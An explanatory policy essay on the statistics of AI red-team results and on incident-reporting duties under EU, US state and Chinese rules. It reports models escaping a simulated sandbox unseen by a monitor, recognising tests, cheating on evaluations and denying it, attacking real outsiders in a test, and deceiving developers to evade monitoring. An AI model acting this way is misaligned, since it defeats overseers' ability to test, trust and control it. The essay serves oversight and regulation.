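Red-team results also depend on which runs a team leaves out. In December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a study of how well monitoring software can catch misbehaving models, summarised in its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one experiment, models tried to leave a simulated sandbox, an isolated computing environment, without alerting a monitor that could see their actions but not their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45% of its attempts in the weakest sandbox,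 against less than 15% for earlier models, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI excluded the runs in which Mythos refused to try, which were 64% of the total. With those runs included, the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs, which better reflects how it behaved when asked, though the 45% is the better measure of its ability to escape.

AISI ran that test on a pre-release version with the safeguards switched off. A company can test a model with no safeguards, with refusal training only, or as customers get it, with filters and account monitoring as well. The first test is most relevant to theft of the model, and the last to misuse by customers. A single number is of little use unless the report says which version was tested.

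### What a clean result rules out

Suppose the company fixes the weakness and runs 3,000 new attacks, none of which works. It still can't conclude that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the highest p that would still produce such a clean run 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln(0.05), rounded up slightly. This is old statistics: *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites versions from 1934 and 1983.

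If 3,000 trials produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of requests to get the expected number of failures. If users send the model 10 million similar requests, that test result is still compatible with 10,000 failures.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10 million similar requests |
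|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 520 | 0.57% | 57,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

The true number may be far lower, or zero. But the bound assumes a perfect judge. If the judge misses half the failures, every bound in the table doubles.

The second row is the size of AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examines how much a clean result on it, meaning no failures, should change someone's mind. An official might start out thinking it equally likely that a model fails on 1% or on 0.5% of requests. After 520 clean trials, the official should put the chance of the higher rate at about 7%, so the test was well worth running. If the two rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers the chance of the higher rate only from 50% to about 44%.

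Kaur compared eight test suites with this standard and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. This is a problem for regulators because the laws on systemic-risk and frontier models mostly concern the catastrophic harms. A red team can easily run 3,000 short chats, but not 3 million attacks on a simulated network.

Developers can extrapolate from red-team results to estimate how a model will behave over many more queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) gives each query a continuous risk score instead of a pass or fail, and projects how the worst scores will grow as the number of queries rises. The method needs orders of magnitude fewer queries than deployment would bring, but it works only to the extent that the test queries resemble what users later send.

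Developers' own reports of zero failures are hard to use even in the simple 3/n calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) looked at one zero or near-zero result from each of several developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counted tasks and gave the model 30 tries at each. Google counted challenges, with between 5 and 30 tries depending on the difficulty. Because these totals count different things, the companies can't be compared by putting them into 3/n, and a "0%" reported without a count can't be used in the formula at all.

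### Why attackers break the assumption of independence

The 3/n rule requires independent trials that resemble future use, and red-team trials are often near-copies of one another. A team might write 100 requests and reword each one 30 times to get its 3,000 trials. If the model refuses one version, it will probably refuse most of the others. Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

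effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of versions of each request, and ρ is how strongly their results correlate, from 0 to 1. With m = 30 and ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 trials are equivalent to about 194 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to roughly 1.5%. If ρ is 1, they are equivalent to 100. Testers cannot estimate ρ from a test with no failures, because all the results are the same.

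A deeper problem is that the 3/n rule bounds a fixed failure rate, and there is no fixed rate when real attackers learn from each failed attempt and choose the next one accordingly. If one approach in a thousand works every time, a tester who picks approaches at random will measure a failure rate of 0.1%. An attacker who keeps looking until something works can then reuse it or post it online, and the failure rate among people who copy it is close to 100%.

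*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) shows that test results can depend heavily on whether attackers adapt to the defence. The researchers took 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and attacked each with methods adapted to it. Most of the defences then failed more than 90% of the time. The researchers also ran a contest for human attackers, with 10 models, five defences and a first prize of $8,000. The original tests may have been honest, but they measured resistance to attackers who didn't know about the defence, and serious attackers soon learn about it.

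A red-team result should therefore include the attackers' skill. Kaur gives a made-up example of a team that would break an unsafe model nine times in ten and a safe one once in ten. If that team tries once and fails, this is as much evidence of safety as the model passing about 4,400 prompts from an ordinary test set, if the set is meant to distinguish a 0.1% failure rate from a 0.05% one. If a team breaks safe and unsafe models equally often, its failure is no evidence of safety, however high its success rate. So an official should ask what else the team has broken and how long it took.

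### What large tests have found

Public contests bring in far more attackers than any company employs. One contest described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) drew almost 2,000 people, who made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents running on 22 models to break their rules. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. When the researchers replayed a selected set of the attacks, most models broke the rules for 20% to 60% of the targeted behaviours after a single query, and for nearly all of those behaviours after ten. The attacks also worked on models that had not been in the contest.

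The 3.4% success rate includes many failed attempts by people who were still learning, while the replayed attacks were a chosen subset. The replay results are a better guide for a regulator worried about determined attackers. The 3.4% figure may be more useful for estimating how often casual misuse succeeds, though contestants playing to win are not typical users.

AISI and several leading developers sponsored a later contest, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). It tested 13 models from nine companies on 37 behaviours in its two main rounds. Contestants could see how an agent responded before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. A success rate per submission would therefore be higher than a rate per attempt, because people mostly submit attacks that seem to have worked. The organisers also turned off extended reasoning in all but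 three of the models to make comparisons fairer to models that lack it, but the results may not hold for the versions that customers use.

AISI's specialists measured how long they needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. The time rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours, according to the British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They still found a way to bypass every system they tested. The full study, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, draws on two years of work with more than 30 frontier systems.

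Expert time is a more useful measure than a success rate because it is closer to the effort an attack takes. By this measure, developers have made real progress, but a few hours of expert work is not much of an obstacle to a state or a criminal group. If the method gets out, only the first attacker has to spend those hours.

### Models that suspect a test

All of this assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. That is doubtful when a model suspects it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

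The 96% measures how often the model raised the possibility that it was being tested. It does not show that the model changed its behaviour in any of those runs. Suppose, as a worst case, that a model fails on 1% of real requests but recognises 96% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. It would then fail only 0.04% of test trials, and its chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure would be about 30%. Without the awareness, that chance would be practically zero. If the model did get through without a failure, the company would in effect have run only the 120 trials the model didn't recognise, so the upper bound on the real failure rate would be 2.5%.

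The evidence on how awareness of being tested affects models is mixed. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in real use at OpenAI. The tests were long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations, although most people worry about the reverse. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose shifted the results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

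A small experiment by a forum writer may be compatible with this finding, though it seems at first to contradict it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's barely moved, from 57% to 53%. But the added line included the statement that the benchmark "measures agent behaviour", which reveals the purpose of the test as well as the fact that it is a test. peralice calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative.

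Companies could measure how evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, affects its behavior, and include this with their results. Anthropic looks for signs of this awareness with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. It gave 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts a high score, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. A high score is supposed to mean that awareness shaped something the model did. cheema objects that Anthropic published little or nothing on whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because nobody can correct the test results without knowing the direction and size of the effect.

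Counting how often models mention being tested will probably become a less reliable way to tell whether they recognise tests. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. For earlier models the limit was about 6 minutes. A model that can reason that much without writing it down may be able to work out that it is in a test and leave no sign of this in the transcript.

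Evaluation awareness weakens clean results more than bad ones. In July 2026 Claude Mythos 5 attacked real outsiders during an AISI test, having often reasoned that such people were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, when the situation was rerun in simulation, the model's justifications for this belief were invalid. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think nothing is real. An official can therefore take a reported failure more or less at face value, and should ask about awareness mainly when the report is clean.

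### Models that cheat on tests

Cheating can instead make a model look more capable than it is. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same set-up. For example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

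METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It instead based its conclusion that the model could not fully automate AI research on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. If a company sent a regulator only one of the three rows, the information would be accurate but would omit the most important thing about the test.

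AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked tried to cheat on its hacking tests at least some of the time. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than others. When asked afterwards, the models often failed to admit to cheating, and they called it wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. AISI therefore reads transcripts by hand for all its published capability tests and uses a second AI model to flag suspicious runs. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating inflated its published results.

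In the invented company's test, some of the 31 break-ins by the version without refusal training might not have been real, because the model could have found the answer in a badly protected file. Officials would need to see transcripts to know, which is a good reason for the Code's requirement to attach samples. Cheating is also a finding in itself, because a model that ignores the limits of a test may ignore other limits too.

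METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated fairly openly and that OpenAI told it about internal incidents, which suggested that the company would also notice worse behaviour. METR wrote that it could become more worried if a future model showed far fewer such problems, since the model might have learned to hide them. If a company reports fewer problems each year, a regulator can't tell from the reports alone whether its models are behaving better or have learned to hide the problems. METR thinks that finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

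### Objections to mandatory sharing

The first objection is that red-team results can help attackers. If a report details attacks that worked on one model, they may also work on others, as the contest attacks did on models outside the contest. The usual reply is that companies should share the details through confidential channels. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, recommend publishing most documentation but allow companies to leave out security vulnerabilities, especially if auditors or similar bodies can see them.

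That reply is reasonable but incomplete, because an office that holds working attacks on every leading model would be a target for any foreign intelligence service. Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires authorities to request only the data they strictly need and to protect it adequately. Officials could also read the most dangerous transcripts on the company's premises instead of keeping copies. But secrecy also makes defence harder. If attacks carry over from one model to another, the other developers need a warning, and a regulator that receives everyone's results is well placed to give one.

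Companies also object that results expose trade secrets, such as how a model was trained or what it will be able to do next. Some evidence suggests that this problem is manageable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. METR published it with a statement that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can therefore learn whether the secrets would have changed the result without seeing them.

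The arrangement depended on the companies' goodwill, though. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but it also notes that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust oversight. A company can reasonably check a report for secrets, but a veto over the findings is much harder to defend. A legal duty to share results with a regulator would remove that veto, at least over what the regulator sees.

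The most serious objection is that a duty triggered by testing rewards companies that test less. Suppose the law requires companies to report any failures they find, and a model fails 1% of the time. A company that runs 100 trials has a 37% chance of finding nothing to report. A company that runs 3,000 trials on the same model will almost certainly find about 30 failures and look worse. Arnold and Llerena make this argument about risk assessments in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), which they wrote after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test. They say that if the law sets no minimum for an assessment, companies have a reason to skip it or do it badly.

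Their main answer is to set a minimum, as the EU's Code does. US state laws leave companies much more freedom to design their own tests. But a minimum has to cover more than the number of trials. If a law required only 3,000 trials, a company could comply by rewording 100 easy requests 30 times each. The attackers' skill, the hours they spent and the variety of what they tried matter more, but are harder to write into a rule.

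Arnold and Llerena also favour periodic reports. If a report is due every few months, a company can't avoid reporting by not testing, and has less reason to rush its tests before a launch. They credit this point to evaluators such as METR, whose assessment of the four companies covered a fixed month and was not tied to a release. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that no company suffers for being the first to find a problem. Such reports would help governments follow the general trend, but the AI Office can't use anonymous data to supervise a particular model.

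Regulators could remove much of the incentive to test less by judging a company on the upper bound for its failure rate rather than on the number of failures it found. More testing usually lowers that bound, even if it turns up some failures. A company with no failures in 100 trials can only claim a failure rate below 3%. One that ran 3,000 varied trials and found a single failure can claim a rate below about 0.16%, and it can fix the failure it found.

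## Which incidents must be reported, and how fast

Some failures will show up only after a model is released, even with thorough testing, and regulators then depend on incident reports. Suppose the hypothetical company with the hacking model releases it, and criminals get around the safeguards and use it to break into a hospital's network. The company's duty to report the attack depends on the harm that followed, where the company does business, and how much it knows about its model's part in the attack.

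### What counts as a serious incident in the EU

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four kinds of harm. Point 49 of the European Commission's *Article 3*, the official online text of the Act's definitions, lists them:

- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
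- a breach of EU rules meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The bar for deaths and injuries is fairly low, because harm to one person is enough. Taylor Wessing (2025) summarises draft guidance under which serious harm to health includes conditions that put someone in hospital or keep them there longer, and even temporary impairment of a bodily function. The bar for infrastructure is much higher, because the disruption must be "irreversible". On a plain reading, that rules out a blackout that engineers repair within a day, unless it also causes one of the other harms.

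The hospital break-in might not qualify by itself. It would if a patient was seriously harmed because doctors couldn't open the records, and it probably would if the criminals copied the records, since data protection is a fundamental right in the EU.

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", but it sets no number of days. The reports must also cover possible corrective measures and, "as appropriate", go to national authorities.

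The duty falls on model providers, even though the definition of a serious incident refers to AI systems, such as a hacking tool that someone else built on the provider's model. Article 55 doesn't specify how closely the model must be tied to the harm. The Act's *Recital 115* says the duty arises when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". "Causes" sounds stricter than the definition's "directly or indirectly leads to". "Development" suggests that an accident during training or testing could count, although the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used only for research before release.

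A separate duty in Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, meaning those used in sensitive areas such as hiring or critical infrastructure. The September draft guidance mentioned above (European Commission, 2025) covers only Article 73 and expressly excludes model providers. Model providers can still use its interpretations, because both duties use the same definition.

One company may have to file both kinds of report. Under amendments that took effect in July 2026, a company that makes both a model and a high-risk system built on it must generally report the system's incidents to the AI Office instead of a national authority. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the same amendments postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and for others to August 2028. Until those obligations apply, model providers' duty to report incidents will probably matter more.

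### What the Code of Practice adds

Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice, set out in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines. It also covers how signatories should find incidents. The company in the example might well hear about the attack from the police or a newspaper before noticing anything in its own logs. Measure 9.1 therefore requires signatories to review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell users, and companies that build on the model, about any direct channels for reporting incidents.

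Signatories have to start tracking relevant information before an incident happens, because by the time a company hears about one, the information may be scattered across several firms or overwritten. They must keep whatever they gather under Commitment 9 for at least five years.

Measure 9.2 lists nine items that the company must report to the best of its knowledge:

1. when the incident began and ended
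2. the harm, and who suffered it
3. the chain of events that led to it
4. which model was involved
5. what material documents the model's involvement
6. what the company has done or intends to do in response
7. what it recommends that the authorities do
8. a root cause analysis, covering the model's outputs, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed or that someone got around
9. any connected patterns from the company's monitoring, such as data on near misses

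The first report needs only items 1 to 7. If the company doesn't yet know something, it must record that in the report. The deadline depends on the type of harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due after the company learns of that involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and stolen model weights | 5 days |
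| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights rules | 15 days |

The company must report even if it only suspects, "with reasonable likelihood", that its model led to the harm. The Code allows later reports in "exceptional circumstances", a term it doesn't define.

The deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days match those for high-risk systems in Article 73, whose current text appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Code added the five-day deadline, which doesn't correspond to any of the four harms in the Act. Because the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing reading, a company whose model weights (the trained numbers inside the model) had been stolen, with no further harm, could argue that it had no serious incident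 to report. A signatory would have trouble with this argument because the Code lists stolen weights by name, but a company that never signed could make it more easily.

Article 73 has a useful rule that Commitment 9 lacks. After an incident, the provider of a high-risk system must tell the authorities before investigating in a way that alters the system and could affect later findings about the cause. A model provider under the Code could retrain its model the next day. That may be right for safety, but officials might then be unable to reproduce the incident.

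### A worked timeline

Suppose the company learns on 1 March that its model was involved in the attack on the hospital, and that the attack was a serious cybersecurity breach.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The company learns of its model's involvement, and the clock starts |
| 6 March | First report due, with items 1 to 7 |
| 3 April | Update due, four weeks after the first report |
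| 20 April | The company resolves the incident |
| 19 June | Final report due, 60 days after resolution, with all nine items |

The update is due on 3 April only if the company used all five days for its first report. If it reported on 4 March, the update would be due on 1 April. If the incident were still unresolved in May, another update would be due by 1 May.

The company's first deadline would be 3 March if the attack caused serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If a patient died as a result of the attack, the company would have ten days, until 11 March, to report the death, but it would still have to report the breach by 6 March. If the same criminals attacked ten hospitals in similar ways within the reporting period, the company could cover them all in its reports on the first attack.

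An incident counts as resolved once the company has adopted measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The company initially judges this for itself. Its root cause analysis could therefore arrive as late as 19 June, 110 days after it learned of its model's involvement, or later if the incident stayed open. The updates must include further information as it becomes available, so a cooperative company would send the analysis sooner. The timing matters because officials who want to warn other developers need to know how the attackers got around the safeguards.

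According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, the Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, with fields that follow Commitment 9. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* suggests that the form lacks a field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

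Neither the Commission nor the Code treats reporting an incident as an admission of wrongdoing. act legal compares this with EU data-protection law, where notifying the authorities of a breach does not automatically lead to sanctions, but adds that it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice. Companies have some reason to worry, because a report can still describe wrongdoing in detail even if it does not count as an admission.

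### Critical safety incidents in US state laws

California, New York and Illinois require developers to report "critical safety incidents", which the three laws define identically, according to Arnold and Llerena. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
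- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and only if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three kinds require actual harm. For a catastrophic risk, the harm must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Deception is the only kind that a developer may have to report when no harm has occurred, and only if several conditions hold at once.

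The hospital attack would probably not be reportable in any of the three states, even if a patient died. The criminals didn't steal the weights, the model did what its users wanted, and one death is far below the catastrophic threshold. The EU would require a report of the same death. But if a model hid its actions from the company's monitoring during ordinary internal work, without harming anyone, the states might require a report even though the EU would treat it as a near miss.

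California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to its Office of Emergency Services. New York gives them 72 hours to report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours start when there is a determination that an incident has occurred, or when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois also allows 72 hours, with reports going to its Emergency Management Agency and attorney general, according to Illinois Senate Democrats. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. In California and New York, the 24-hour report goes to an authority appropriate to the incident, such as the police.

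Reports in California and New York can be very short. They must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer may send more information later but doesn't have to. New York's officials will hear about incidents sooner than California's but may receive only a paragraph, whereas the AI Office should eventually receive a root cause analysis.

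The public will learn even less, since both states exempt the reports from their public-records laws. California's emergency office must produce an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's first summary is due a year later. Given the definition of a reportable incident, a count of zero in California's first summary would not be surprising, and it wouldn't mean that nothing had gone wrong.

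Both states may also let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead, if it is roughly as strict or stricter. New York would still require a copy of every report sent to federal authorities. California's law has no such requirement, so its emergency office could have no reports to summarise.

China relies mainly on general cybersecurity rules. Since November 2025, companies that run networks there have had to report larger cybersecurity incidents, such as a leak of more than a million people's personal data. Most have four hours to report, and operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. These rules cover AI developers, but they don't cover harms unrelated to cybersecurity, such as a chatbot giving lethal medical advice. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require services to report illegal content and illegal use, but set no deadline in hours or days.

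| Where | What triggers a report | First report | Who receives it | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU (Code of Practice) | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breach of fundamental-rights rules, serious infrastructure disruption or serious cybersecurity breach | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution |
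| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority for urgent notices | Optional |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent danger | Office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority for urgent notices | Optional |
| Illinois, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent danger | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | Not compared here |
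| China, cybersecurity rules | Larger cybersecurity incidents | 4 hours for most companies; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Provincial internet regulator for most companies | Full report within 30 days of dealing with the incident |
| China, generative AI rules | Illegal content or illegal use | No fixed number of days | The relevant authorities | None specified |

### Near misses

Suppose the hospital's security software had blocked the attack. The Code would call this a near miss, meaning that a serious incident could have happened but did not. The company would have learned that criminals can defeat its safeguards, but it would not have to file an incident report.

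The AI Office might still find out about the near miss in two ways. If a later attack succeeded, the company would have to include any connected near misses in its report on that attack. If the near miss materially undermined the company's case that its model was safe enough, the company would have to update its Model Report. In both cases, the company decides whether the near miss is important enough to mention.

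Near misses usually come before the first harm, so a regulator that is told only about harm misses these early warnings. If a weakness leads to harm once in every 50 times that someone exploits it, there will be an average of 49 near misses before the first harm.

New York's legislature originally passed a broader rule. According to the New York State Senate's text of the bill, a "safety incident" had only to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", so an event could qualify without injuring anyone. The National Law Review lists the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of technical controls and unauthorised use of a model among the events the rule covered.

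When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced the definition with California's. Her objection was reasonable, because companies could reasonably disagree about what a "critical failure" of controls is. But lawmakers could have defined these events more precisely instead of adopting California's wording, which requires a developer whose model weights are stolen to report the theft only if it leads to death, injury or a catastrophe.

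Arnold and Llerena doubt that the state laws covered the break-in at Hugging Face, and they argue that developers should have to report model theft and loss of control even when no harm results. They also object to making developers establish deception and increased catastrophic risk before they have to report, because finding out whether either is present often takes an investigation, which the report is supposed to start.

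### When the clock starts

Under the Code, the deadline runs from when the company learns of its model's involvement, not from when the attack happened. If the criminals broke into the hospital on 10 January and the company learned of its model's role on 1 March, a report on 6 March would still be on time, even though it came 55 days after the attack.

Such delays are often innocent. The customer may hold the logs, and if the developer has published the model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own computers without the developer knowing. But the rule also favours companies that don't look hard for incidents, much as a duty to report test failures favours those that test less. The requirement to search news reports and incident databases helps, though a news story about a hacked hospital rarely identifies the model the hackers used.

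Under the Code, a company must report when it suspects that its model caused the harm, but the deadline runs from when it becomes "aware of the involvement" of the model. If on 1 March the company finds an account that probably belongs to the attackers, but is not sure until 20 March, it could argue that its report is due on 25 March. The AI Office could reply that the deadline runs from the first reasonable suspicion, which would better fit the purpose of the rule.

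New York's law handles this better because its clock can start once the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, even if no one at the company has reached that conclusion. Executives couldn't gain time by delaying a formal finding. But the rule doesn't cover a company that never gathered the facts. To close that gap, lawmakers could start the clock when a careful company would have known, as many legal systems do with time limits for lawsuits.

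Shorter deadlines can also hinder the response to an attack, because the engineers who can explain it are usually the people trying to stop it. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice when a full report would interfere with that work, followed by the details once the incident is over. The EU's staged reports already work roughly like this.

### Harm from several systems

Causation is harder to establish when several AI systems contribute to the harm. Criminals attacking a hospital might use one company's model to find a flaw in its software, another company's to write a convincing email to a nurse, and a third company's to sort the stolen records. The first task looks like ordinary security research and the other two look like office work, so the companies might never learn that their models were used in the attack.

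Even if they did, each could argue that it hadn't caused the harm. Lawyers often test causation by asking whether the harm would have happened without a given factor. The criminals could have replaced any of the three models with a competitor's, so by that test none of them caused the attack. The EU rules allow a broader approach, because the Act covers harm that a system leads to "indirectly" and the Code refers to a model's "involvement".

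The Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems may be narrower than the Act. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) say in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* that the guidance assumes a single system causes each incident. They cite petrol stations in Germany, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without explicit coordination, and the 2010 "Flash Crash", when automated trading systems triggered one another and the market lost nearly a trillion dollars within minutes. They want the guidance to cover harm from interactions between systems and harm that builds up over many small events.

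Their examples raise two different problems. In the petrol case, a better rule on causation might not be enough, because higher prices aren't clearly one of the four harms in the Act. The EU would also have to broaden that list. The three-model attack on the hospital fits the existing rules more easily, but evidence is hard to gather because each company sees only its own part.

Another of their examples is less persuasive as a criticism of the rules for model providers. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that state-linked attackers had split a cyberattack into innocent-looking tasks for its model Claude. Fernández Ashman and colleagues argue that the draft guidance would not make this clearly reportable. But the Code lists cyberattacks by name, and Anthropic could see all the tasks because they ran on its own model.

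When evidence is spread across companies, the AI Office is well placed to combine it because it receives reports from all of them. But it could do so only if companies reported suspicious involvement before they had worked out the whole chain of events.

### How high the threshold should be

The main argument for a high threshold is that a lower one would produce too many reports and take up too much staff time. If a chatbot handled 100 million conversations a day and its monitoring software flagged one in a million as a near miss, reporting every near miss would mean 100 reports a day, or 36,500 a year. Each of the 38 people on the AI Office's safety team would have to read about 960 a year from that company alone, and the team could easily overlook the few that mattered. The company would also need staff to write the reports, and those people might be more useful fixing the model.

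A high threshold also makes the duty clearer, because a company can tell more easily whether someone has died than whether an attack nearly succeeded. If the law punishes late reports, lawyers will advise companies to report every doubtful case, which adds to the excess of reports.

On the other side, Arnold and Llerena argue that a threshold of mass harm gives governments little information they wouldn't get anyway. Governments would learn of 50 deaths without a reporting law, although they might need one to learn that an AI model was involved. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as an unexpected capability or a failed safeguard. The argument about the burden of reporting is also weak for the current state laws, because a report with four short items takes little work.

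Much of the disagreement goes away if the law sets different rules for different kinds of events. Companies could immediately report a short list of rare and alarming events, such as the theft of model weights or an agent escaping its test environment, whether or not they caused harm. The periodic reports that Arnold and Llerena favour would suit ordinary near misses. A quarterly summary with totals and a few unusual cases would reduce the 36,500 reports to four.

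Arnold and Llerena also expect the right threshold to change, because an event that is alarming one year may be well understood two years later. Officials would then need the power to adjust the rules. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York gave its Department of Financial Services broad authority to write regulations, while California gave its emergency office no such general power. The New York department could probably clarify what "loss of control" or "deceptive techniques" means, but it could not remove the requirement that a loss of control kill or injure someone, because that is in the statute.

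## Hotlines and other reporting channels for staff, users and researchers

A company can report only what it knows, and other people often learn of problems first. In the hospital attack, an engineer at the company might have warned months earlier that the safeguards were weak, or an outside researcher might have found the same way around them. The hospital's technicians would have seen the attack as it happened. Incident reporting laws don't require any of these people to report, so regulators depend on channels that make reporting easy and safe.

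Companies may also prefer not to hear about problems with their models. Legal scholars cited by Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* warn that fear of lawsuits can deter a developer from documenting its models' risks, because plaintiffs might later use the record to help prove negligence.

### Channels for staff

Employees are often the only people outside management who can see a problem before release. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a report about models that no outsider could have tested freely.

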